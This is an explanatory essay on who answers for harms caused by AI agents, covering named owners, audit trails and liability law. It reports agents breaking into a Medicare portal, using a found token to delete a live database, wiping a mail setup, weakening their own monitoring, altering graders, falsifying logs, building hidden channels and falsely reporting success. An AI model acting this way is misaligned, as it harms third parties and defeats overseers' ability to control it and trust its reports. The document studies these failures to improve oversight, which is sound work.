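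People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, and the results for these instructions were different. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But when the instructions called for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and three other models 98% of the time, whereas many human agents refused, even though they earned more by complying. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. These models are now old and newer ones may refuse more often, but the findings about the people who set the goals do not depend on the model.

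If the head of customer service tells the refund agent to cut refund costs by a fifth, the agent might start refusing valid claims. He never asked for that, and a human clerk might have questioned it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* makes a similar point about a manager who tells an agent to maximise sales leads but leaves every judgement about how to do so to the system. An owner who gives such an instruction is hardly a scapegoat. Recording his exact words beside his name makes it harder for him to claim that someone else chose the agent's method.

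The owner may also prefer not to know. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* summarises a lending experiment whose framework predicts that people who make loan decisions will sometimes want the AI's prediction but avoid its explanation, because an explanation would take away their "moral wiggle room". If that is right, someone at the company has to send the owner the evidence and record that he received it, rather than just make it available.

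### When a named owner can refuse

An owner with a real veto can change what a company deploys. If the refund agent can't go live until the head of customer service signs off, he can demand a warehouse scan first. The software firm then has a reason to build the check.

The named person's veto works only if nobody else can give the approval instead. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, Allan McDonald, who directed the booster rocket project at the manufacturer Morton Thiokol, refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch in the cold. Another manager signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. McDonald was a named person with good evidence and the courage to refuse, but his refusal made no difference because the company could use another manager's signature.

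RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, fell when researchers held participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Greater familiarity with AI did not reliably help, and in one healthcare study people with moderate knowledge over-relied on the system more than novices or experts did. The accountability finding gives the matrix some support, but it concerns people who were making decisions, so it provides little evidence about loan consultants who may only announce them.

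Giving a person authority over a decision is most useful when they know something the system does not. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied an online lender to small businesses whose loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when a decision drew more on soft information, which does not fit easily into a form. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The two American branch managers knew why some of their customers had gone bankrupt, but had few ways to use that knowledge.

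A routine refund involves little soft information, so the head of customer service would gain more from the power to decide which payments need a scan than from the power to overrule individual ones.

### What an owner needs

The arguments on both sides point to four conditions for control: the named person can stop the agent, can see the evidence, has time to use it, and has a say in the agent's limits. Grote, Parker and Crowston call the general idea "control–accountability alignment" in *Taming artificial intelligence*. The retailer's two employees and the German consultants meet these conditions to very different degrees.

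| Condition | Head of customer service | Support worker | German loan consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Only through the engineer | None | None |
| Access to evidence | The log, but not the model's reasons | Customers' complaints | One page of reasons |
| Time | Two hours a day | None set aside | One appointment |
| A say in the limits | He sets them | None | None |

The retailer's matrix makes the head of customer service accountable for small refunds, and he has fairly good control over the agent. Surprisingly, though, the engineer stops the agent after an incident. Unless the head of customer service can order an immediate stop, bad payments may keep going out while he looks for someone to stop the agent.

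The best evidence on the power to stop a system comes from Chen and colleagues, but it concerns the power to decide individual loans. The interviews and the German bank study show what happens when workers lack that power, but neither compares similar workers with and without it, and nobody in any of these studies could switch a system off.

Access to evidence has more direct support, but the results are mixed. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, tested how well people could judge algorithm-assisted credit decisions. On average, explanations that focused on the data worked best. They helped participants challenge faulty logic, such as a failure to use a relevant fact about the customer, but made them worse at noticing that the input data was wrong. A reviewer with such an explanation might see that the refund agent never looked for a scan, but miss that it was looking at the wrong order.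 The seed sorters' experience suggests that people learn to use evidence well when somebody keeps questioning them about it.

The argument for giving reviewers enough time rests mainly on arithmetic. An owner who can check only 1% of the refunds will miss nearly all of the individual mistakes, however careful he is. None of these studies varied how long reviewers had.

The evidence is weakest for giving the named person a say in the agent's limits, although the design-time argument depends on it. The die-rolling experiments support this indirectly, since participants who had to spell out rules cheated less than those who set a general goal. An owner who personally writes the limits may also find it harder to ask for something improper, but nobody has shown that this happens in a company.

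If the named person does not meet these conditions, the company can give them what they lack or name someone else in the matrix. At the German bank, the obvious candidates are the managers who chose the tool and could change how the bank uses it. The consultants could still deliver refusals if they could refer disputed ones to those managers and get an answer.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

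A large retailer or bank could test the two sides directly by randomly assigning reviewers of the same agent to four groups. In two of the groups, each batch of work would have a named owner. One group with named owners and one without could stop the agent and change its limits, while the other two could only comment. All four would have the same logs and number of hours, and the researchers would plant errors among the agent's decisions.

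If naming someone is useful by itself, as supporters of the matrix claim, the named groups should catch more planted errors whether or not they have the power to act. If the critics are right, naming should help only the groups that have that power. The researchers should also record how many bad decisions reach customers, because a reviewer without power might find every error and still be unable to stop the bad decisions.

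The experiment would need about 152 reviewers, 38 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60% between two groups. If the results were independent, each group would need to review about 385 planted errors. But a careless reviewer tends to miss many errors, so each reviewer's results are correlated. With 20 planted errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 750. Testing whether naming affects the powerful and powerless groups differently would take considerably more reviewers.

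A second part would test how blame is assigned. Senior managers would read a file on the same incident and decide what should happen to the named owner. Half of them would read that he could have stopped the agent, and the other half that he could not. If both groups penalised him about equally, the company would have a real crumple zone, and its employees would have good reason to refuse to be named in the matrix.

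## Whether failures could be foreseen and traced to a decision

An incident file can show whether the named owner was able to stop the agent. To judge the owner fairly, a manager also needs to know which earlier decision let the failure happen and whether anyone could have foreseen the danger at the time. The design-time view assumes that such a decision usually exists. If failures mostly come from combinations that nobody could have considered, careful limits will miss them, and blaming whoever set the limits would be unfair. Four cases from 2026 left enough evidence to examine this assumption.

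### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

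OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted data.

The agent needed the web for its task, so somebody at OpenAI gave it access. The tabled documents come from the government's side and are unlikely to show who did. A list of permitted sites, or a stored copy of the pages it needed, would have kept the agent away from the live portal. A ban on hacking would have been harder to enforce, because the attack went through the same page that ordinary researchers use. But the agent had already tried to reach restricted data at another institution, and a program that detected this attempt could have ended the run then.

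There were earlier signs that OpenAI's agents were getting past their limits, though nobody could have been expected to predict an attack on this particular portal. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. The brief describes agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests that bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The Medicare breach happened between those dates. A company that sees its agents reach places they should not has reason to check what else they can reach, even if it can't predict where they will go next.

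Records of the breach also existed long before anyone examined them. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff there noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, 92 days after the breach.

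OpenAI answered for the breach as a company. Australia's prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company conceded to an inquiry that its initial responses "fell short". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider making such reports mandatory, with deadlines. It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks better than a novel incident like this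 one.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In September, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents, the first it had disclosed under a new framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

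In October, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The agents were doing routine coding tasks (Zorz, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

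Investigators can still trace a failure to a human decision without knowing why the agent acted as it did. An agent can weaken its monitoring only if it can change the monitoring system, and people decide whether it can. Locking a coding agent out may not be practical, because maintaining such systems may be part of its job. A company could instead let the agent propose changes but require someone on another team to approve them before they take effect. That limit would work whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions or had some other reason for weakening the monitoring.

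The disclosures are useful, but OpenAI decides what to include, so they do not show how often agents fail. Under Bovens's definition, they also count as accountability only if an outside body can question the company and impose consequences.

### A mail account reset to protect a secret

The mail-server failure that Cheong and colleagues cite comes from an experiment that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They set up six agents, each on an isolated virtual machine with its own email account and access to a chat server. The agents had unrestricted access to the command line and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights are public. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The researchers found at least ten significant security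 breaches. They wanted to show that such failures can occur, so they did not estimate how often.

A researcher asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Nobody had given Ash a tool for deleting email, so it eventually proposed resetting the whole mail setup. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its local mail setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still in the account on the mail provider's website.

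The agent asked for approval twice, but it asked the wrong person, so its requests did not provide good oversight. Shapira and colleagues say they cannot settle who is responsible when an agent has to choose between its owner's interests and a promise to somebody else. It is clearer who made the reset possible, because the researchers describe the permissions they granted. They had deliberately left the agents exposed to test how they could fail.

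### A deleted database at a software company

The ordinary company in this comparison is PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was running in Cursor, a code editor, on a Claude model. By Crane's account, it had a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. It found an access token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Railway kept backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

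PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. Crane said Railway had not warned that the token could also delete data, and he blamed both Railway and Cursor for failed safeguards. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the company's system deletes data when a user, or a user's agent, logs in and requests it. Railway later recovered the data and added a delay to that kind of deletion.

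Both firms had a point, since PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it and Railway had decided how powerful its tokens would be. Railway was better placed to foresee the danger because it knew what the token could do. It also added a delay quickly afterward, which suggests that the precaution would have been practical beforehand.

### What the cases have in common

| | Medicare portal | Weakened monitoring | Mail reset | PocketOS database |
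|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Broke into a government server | Weakened checks on itself | Wiped its owner's mail setup | Deleted live data and backups |
| Permission that made it possible | Access to live websites | Ability to change monitoring | Unrestricted command line | A token that could delete data |
| Who granted it | OpenAI | OpenAI | The researchers | PocketOS, on terms set by Railway |
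| What was on record | The run, which OpenAI reviewed weeks later | The change, despite one agent's denial | The permissions and the conversation | The token, but not a limit to its purpose |
| Who answered | OpenAI, after a delay | OpenAI, by publishing | The researchers, in their paper | Each firm, partly by blaming the other |

In every case, an investigator can trace the failure to an organisation that gave the agent the permission it used, but tracing it to a person is harder. OpenAI's public apology is an example of what Thompson warned about, where an organisation takes responsibility as a whole and outsiders cannot tell who made the decision. That may be acceptable to the Australian government, which wanted disclosure and better safeguards, but it is less useful to an OpenAI employee who wants to know which approval process needs to change.

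### Five links from an effect to a person

To trace a harm to a decision, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, whom it was acting for, what authority it had, what it did and what happened as a result. If any of this information is missing, the investigator may identify the wrong person or be unable to continue.

At Services Australia, the agent's identity was missing, and the agency learned whose agent had entered its portal through an email from OpenAI. In the mail case, the weak link was the one to the person, since a log that recorded only "user approved" would have made the reset look properly authorised. At PocketOS, the missing link was authority, because the token let its holder enter the account but did not limit the agent to managing web addresses. Ash's false report broke the link between the action and its effect, and the owner discovered that the email was still there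 only by checking the provider's website.

Small gaps in an organisation's records can leave many failures untraceable. If it records each of five links correctly in 90% of cases, and the gaps are independent, it can trace only about 59% of failures (0.9⁵) back to a decision. To trace 90%, it has to record each link correctly about 98% of the time.

### Three proposals for keeping the trail

The broadest proposal, from Hu and colleagues in May 2026, is a provenance record that covers the steps an agent took and the parties behind each component. The record must also show each party's causal contribution and what that party knew or should have known beforehand. Causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's decisions were removed. Hu and colleagues judge a party's knowledge by what a reasonably informed actor in the same role would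 have foreseen, so that nobody gains by failing to investigate.

In the coffee-machine case, the loss happened, so its probability given those events is 1. If a reviewer would have caught the mistake half the time, the decision to let payments through unreviewed contributed 0.5. If a clearer tracking status would have reduced the probability to 0.1, the parcel company contributed 0.9, but this counts only if the company should have foreseen that a retailer's agent would misread its message.

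These two figures total 1.4, but Hu and colleagues want the parties' shares and a further institutional share to total 1, so somebody has to scale the figures down. Multiplying them by 0.5 gives 0.25 and 0.45 and leaves 0.30 for institutions, while multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.35 and 0.63 and leaves only 0.02. Both results satisfy the definitions, because the institutional share is whatever remains. The final percentages therefore depend on a scaling factor that the formula does not specify. The record would still be valuable, but mainly for its evidence about causes and foresight.

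Hu and colleagues tested a more modest part of the idea. They trained monitors to predict from the first steps of an agent's run whether it was about to fail, using four sets of tasks that included web navigation and customer service. The monitors did much better than chance and than a language model without special training. On the web tasks, one warning sign was a badly matched search, which typically occurred a quarter of the way through a run and came with a failure risk of about 0.51, so people could have time to intervene. The monitors do not identify who caused a failure. Hu and colleagues assign responsibility for the bad search to the developer of the agent's search skill, but they did not test this judgement.

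Du and Chen's system Audita, published in August, focuses on establishing causes. Every party signs its messages with a secret key and cites the messages it is acting on. The system seals the messages in batches so that any later changes can be detected. At the retailer, the refund agent's payment request would cite the parcel company's status message, and the payment program would cite the request.

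After a loss, Audita first discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then removes each remaining message in turn, or adds an action that somebody should have taken, and reruns the incident to see whether the loss still occurs. Finally, it checks whether each party broke a duty registered in advance. The refund agent would have caused the loss in any case, but it would have breached a duty only if the retailer had registered the rule "no refund without a warehouse scan".

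Du and Chen tested this on groups of agents that solved school mathematics problems with planted faults. They scored each method by how far its assessment of responsibility was from the correct one, so lower scores are better. The version of Audita meant for real use scored 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best rival, a game theory method called the Shapley value, and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. With the smallest model, however, the Shapley method was more accurate than Audita. In 95–98% of the failures, two parties shared responsibility, usually the agent that made the error and the one that should have caught it.

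Du and Chen also simulated accidents among factory robots. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language-model judges always assigned it to someone, even though "none" was an allowed answer. This is a strong reason not to ask a chatbot who caused an incident. Audita's perfect scores on these simulations are less impressive, since the correct answers were based on the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses.

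Audita would be harder to use in real deployments, because it can repeat an incident exactly only if the company controls the model and can reproduce its conditions. A retailer that rents a model over the internet usually cannot do this and has to rely on repeated, approximate reruns. The system also misses any influence that bypasses the recorded messages, and it depends on nobody stealing a signing key. Its most important finding for the design-time view is that the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases when Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the registered duties. Even an excellent audit therefore depends on which duties people registered before the incident.

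The register that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October would record some of those earlier decisions. Every agent would have a named owner, who would state its purpose in one line. Its permissions would go no further than that purpose, and it would stop on a set date unless somebody renewed it. They compare an entry to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited, revocable authority in writing. They report no trial of the register and acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not establish that it would work.

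| Link | Provenance record | Audita | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Map of components | Signing key | Entry for each agent |
| Person | Party behind each component | Holder of the key | Named owner |
| Authority | Obligations agreed before deployment | Registered duties | Purpose, permissions and expiry |
| Action | Steps in the run | Signed message | Record kept by a separate system |
| Effect | Estimated contribution to the harm | Checked by rerunning the incident | Outcome noted afterwards |

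The register is the weakest at explaining a failure but by far the easiest to start. It would also give Audita the duties it needs. At PocketOS, recording in the register that the token was only for web addresses would have prompted someone to check whether Railway could enforce that limit.

A register can't help with agents that nobody enters in it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. They treat the figures as rough, and the vendor of control tools that paid for the survey had an interest in alarming results. An organisation with one forgotten test agent would also count the same as one with hundreds. The practical answer is to issue access tokens only to registered agents.

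### Why the agent must not write the record

An investigator needs a record that the agent could not have changed. During OpenAI's security tests, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified logs of their own activity, according to the UN panel's brief. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, each agent kept daily logs and a long-term memory in files that it could edit. If Ash's owner had relied on Ash's report, he would have wrongly believed that the email was gone.

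An agent's false report misleads the investigator just as much when it comes from ignorance as when it comes from an attempt to avoid correction. Ash, for example, may have had no way of seeing that its reset had not affected the provider's copy.

The retailer should therefore have the payment program record payments and the warehouse record deliveries, and give the agent no permission to edit either record. It should also restrict editing by its own staff, since an engineer who made a mistake might want to alter the log. The file should still include the agent's explanation, as a claim to check. Audita handles such explanations well, because an agent that signs a false statement cannot later claim to have made a different one.

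Even an accurate log is of limited use if the model reviewing it has the same blind spots as the model that acted. This problem may be growing: Goel and colleagues, cited by Ghanem, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Human reviewers also lose some independence if they read the reviewing model's verdict first, so they should see the records before the verdict.

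### Missing limits and unforeseen combinations

After a failure, people can almost always find a limit that would have prevented it. The PocketOS deletion required a powerful token, a file the agent could reach and a command that took effect immediately. Changing any one of these would have prevented the deletion. When an accident depends on many conditions, there are many limits that would have stopped it, so even a freak accident looks preventable afterwards. It is fairer to ask whether somebody should have chosen one of those limits in advance.

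The PocketOS case meets this test most clearly. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. A token for managing web addresses that can also delete a database plainly violates this principle. The principle also covers the unrestricted command line in the mail case and the agents that could weaken their own monitoring. In all three cases, the risk from excessive permissions was foreseeable even though the agent's route to the failure was surprising.

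The Medicare breach is a mixed case. OpenAI probably could not have foreseen the flaw in the portal, and giving a research agent web access was reasonable. But OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards from an agent that could reach live websites, and had seen signs of trouble since May. It could have limited which sites the agent could reach without knowing about the flaw.

The best candidate for a combination that nobody had considered comes from the same security tests at OpenAI. Agents in runs that were supposed to be separate found a way to communicate through a shared message board, though each run might have looked acceptable by itself. OpenAI found the board and wiped it, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. The people who set the limits can be excused for not foreseeing the first board, but much less for the second, because the danger was known by then.

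Testing every combination of components in advance is not a realistic alternative. Hu and colleagues would require developers to check all combinations that might be active together, but 20 components that could all run at once form more than a million combinations of two or more. A limit at the boundary avoids much of this work because it can block a deletion whichever combination led to it. It cannot block harms made up of many permitted actions, such as the email agent's refusals of students, or the gradual shifts in a feedback loop that Tibebu and Shemtaga tried to capture in their theorem.

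Four cases are too few to show which kind of failure is more common, and they are not a random sample. Companies and researchers are more likely to publish failures they can explain. Harm caused by a combination of components may also go unnoticed, because each component's log looks normal.

A blind review would give better evidence. Researchers could collect 20 systems that later failed and 20 similar ones that did not, and describe each as it stood the day before the failure or, for those that did not fail, on a matching date. Security engineers who did not know the outcomes would write the limits they considered reasonable for each system. The researchers would then replay the failures and a sample of ordinary tasks under those limits. If the limits stopped most failures while letting ordinary work continue, there would be grounds to ask the people who set the original limits to justify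 them. If the limits stopped few failures, or did so only by blocking much of the useful work, that would suggest the failures came from combinations that nobody could reasonably have been expected to prevent.

Twenty failures would give only a rough answer. If the engineers' limits stopped 16 of them, the true share could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The researchers would also need to know exactly what each agent was allowed to do the day before it failed. They could find this in a dated register if companies kept the old entries and were willing to share them.

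## Whether the law makes those who set the limits pay

A company has more reason to keep a dated register and choose its agent's limits carefully if it has to pay for the harm the agent does. People who assign accountability before deployment must spend money early to prevent harm that may fall on somebody else. How much of that harm they must pay for depends on courts and legislatures.

### When a limit is worth its price

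Only the retailer lost money on the coffee-machine refund, so it already had a reason to prevent another. Suppose it responds by letting the agent charge customers' cards again when the warehouse has no scan of their returned goods. One night the scanner fails, and the agent charges 400 customers £240 each for goods they had returned.

A program that blocks such charges whenever the scanner stops sending data would have prevented this. If the scanner fails like this once in five years, the expected harm is £96,000 / 5 = £19,200 a year, so a program that costs the retailer £3,000 a year is well worth having. But the retailer will compare that price with what it expects to pay, not with what customers lose. If only one customer in ten notices the charge and claims the money back, the retailer expects to pay £1,920 a year, so leaving the program out is cheaper. The program saves the retailer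 money only if the retailer expects to bear at least 16% of the loss (3,000 / 19,200).

The software firm that sells the agent could solve the problem for less. If it has 200 retailers as clients and can build one check for all of them at £40,000 a year, the check costs £200 a year for each retailer. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A large retailer that bears the loss can pay the software firm to build the check, but a small shop may not know that it needs one.

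Kolt suggests a similar test for AI agents, based on each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. These two factors can point to different companies. The software firm may have ten employees and little money, while the wealthy model company has never seen the warehouse's data.

### Four legal rules and a kitchen fire

Most of the 400 customers can recover their £240 without proving that anybody was careless, because the retailer took money it was not owed. Compensation for other harms is harder to get. Suppose a customer complains that her internet-connected coffee machine is leaking. The agent restarts it remotely to see whether the fault clears, and the wet machine starts a fire that does £20,000 of damage to her kitchen. Four rules could help her, though their details vary between countries.

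| Rule | What she has to prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, which caused the fire | Whoever was careless |
| Vicarious liability | The agent did something wrongful in the course of the retailer's work | The retailer, even if it was careful |
| Strict product liability | The agent's software was defective, which caused the fire | The manufacturer, even if it was careful |
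| Joint liability | Several parties are liable for the same fire | Any one of them, for the full amount |

### What reasonable care means for an agent

In a negligence claim, the customer would argue that a reasonable retailer would not have let its agent restart a leaking machine. The retailer might reply that no employee knew what the agent was doing. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) rejects this kind of defence, arguing that people should not get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. It argues that since AI agents lack human intentions, courts should judge the people who design, train and use them by objective standards. Ordinary users would owe reasonable care, and a firm whose agent manages clients' money would owe the highest care, as a human trustee does.

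This is a sensible principle, but its effect depends on what kind of human worker the court compares the agent to. An employer usually pays for an employee's carelessness at work, while someone who hires an independent contractor often doesn't pay for the contractor's. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The man may be liable for the hack if the court compares the agent to an employee. He probably isn't liable if the court compares it to a travel agent he hired, unless he was careless in choosing or instructing it.

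The user's permission does not determine what an agent may do to others. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that in March a US federal court provisionally blocked a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity from logging into its users' Amazon accounts. The users had agreed to the access, but Amazon had not. The case later went to an appeals court.

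Kolt finds a useful guide in American agency law, which makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. That covers several decisions made before the harm. But he doubts that courts should limit liability to foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable. Their unpredictability may be less of a problem than he suggests, because courts often require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A retailer could foresee that restarting faulty appliances might start a fire, even if it could not foresee which appliance would cause it.

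The customer would have more trouble suing the software firm or the model company for negligence. Cheong and colleagues point out that the same harmful output could come from poor testing, from a risk the developer knew about, or from a deliberate trade-off to avoid something worse. An outsider without internal logs can rarely tell which. Courts also have little basis for deciding what a careful developer would have done, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives this as one reason negligence claims against software developers have rarely succeeded. In many countries, judges also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

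### Why an agent is an awkward employee

Vicarious liability does not depend on whether the retailer was careful. Some scholars want companies to pay for their AI agents' wrongs as they do for their employees', and a few would treat the AI provider as the employer.

Cheong and colleagues think the doctrine of employer liability fits AI agents badly. Under it, an employer is liable only for wrongs an employee commits within the "scope of employment". Courts decide what that includes by looking at typical human failings and motives, asking, for example, whether the employee was acting for himself or whether the employer could have expected the lapse. Being drunk during working hours can fall within a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. An AI agent does not get drunk or tired and has no private errands, so these tests are little help in deciding when it has acted outside that scope.

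A court could treat everything a refund agent does as part of its job. That would be workable, but it would in effect be strict liability, covering even an agent that broke into another company's server to check a delivery. The court would also still have to decide who counts as the agent's employer. The House of Lords faced a similar question in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), after a harbour board had hired out a crane with its driver. The hirer told the driver what to move, and the contract called the driver the hirer's servant, but the Lords held the board liable for his carelessness because it still controlled how he worked the crane. The retailer likewise tells its agent what to achieve, while the software firm and the model company largely determine how it works. A court that followed this reasoning might hold one of those two companies liable, whatever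 their contracts with the retailer said.

Basing a principal's liability on how much control it exercises can also be dangerous. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could then escape liability by controlling their agents less. Under such a test, the retailer would have a stronger defence if it removed the £300 limit than if it enforced it.

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay propose letting courts attribute an AI agent's conduct to people or firms without making the agent a legal person. They argue that this would achieve the practical aims for which others propose personhood. According to PYMNTS, an American court has let discrimination claims against the software company Workday proceed on the agency-law theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling does not establish that Workday did anything wrong.

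### Defective software and shared bills

Strict product liability focuses on the manufacturer rather than the retailer. The customer would have to show that the agent was defective, perhaps because nothing stopped it from restarting an appliance that someone had reported as leaking. Of the four rules, this is the most likely to apply to a provider, because a customer can use it against a company she has no contract with.

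The weakness of product liability is that a defect may be hard to distinguish from a badly set limit. If the software firm told retailers in its documentation to switch off remote restarts for leaking machines, and a retailer left them on, the firm will argue that its product was safe as sold. Ayres and Balkin would make each company's duty depend on whether it trained the original model, adapted it or offered it to users. They also would not let a warning excuse a careless design.

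Joint liability lets a customer collect her full damages from any one of the companies at fault. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the £20,000 to the retailer, 30% to the software firm and 20% to the model company, and the software firm has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the customer gets £14,000. Under joint liability, she can collect all £20,000 from the retailer, which can then recover £4,000 from the model company and is left paying £16,000.

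This partly answers the fifth view, because the victim gets her money even if the companies never agree on how to divide the blame. But whichever solvent company she sues may have to pay more than its share. A model company with 5% of the blame might have to pay for a fire caused almost entirely by a retailer's recklessness, and might respond by refusing to supply small retailers.

### The law at the end of 2026

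In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early ruling on automated customer service, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but another page on the airline's website said he could not. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

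This ruling supports Ayres and Balkin's principle, but it is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. The deployer had to pay, but the passenger did not sue whoever had built the chatbot, so the ruling does not settle whether the provider would also be liable.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies the same idea by barring defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the excuse that Medsker and Virmani criticised, but a customer still has to establish a ground for liability. Defendants can also still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. After the kitchen fire, for example, the software firm could still blame the retailer.

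The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these decisions in advance. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The German loan consultants who could not overrule their bank's tool would not meet the requirement for authority. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or puts another system to a high-risk use.

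Most of this does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for high-risk systems built into products such as machinery is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body.

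An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the Act's transparency duties apply to it if the retailer sells in the EU. The law firm COBALT notes that these duties have been in force since 2 August 2026 and include making sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, so the owner of the burnt kitchen would need another law to get compensation.

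The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software is a product. Under the directive, the customer could sue the software firm as manufacturer and, if a defect in the model caused the fire, the model company as the maker of a component. Both would then be jointly liable, and neither could use a contract to exclude its liability to her. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer, and this might include a retailer that rebuilt the agent.

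The directive also helps customers prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the customer may only have to show that a defect or its causal role was likely. In most cases, a company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

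These rules would help the customer with the burnt kitchen much more than the 400 who were overcharged. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the late fee an overcharged customer pays when her rent cheque bounces. This is a serious limit because much of what business agents do is move money.

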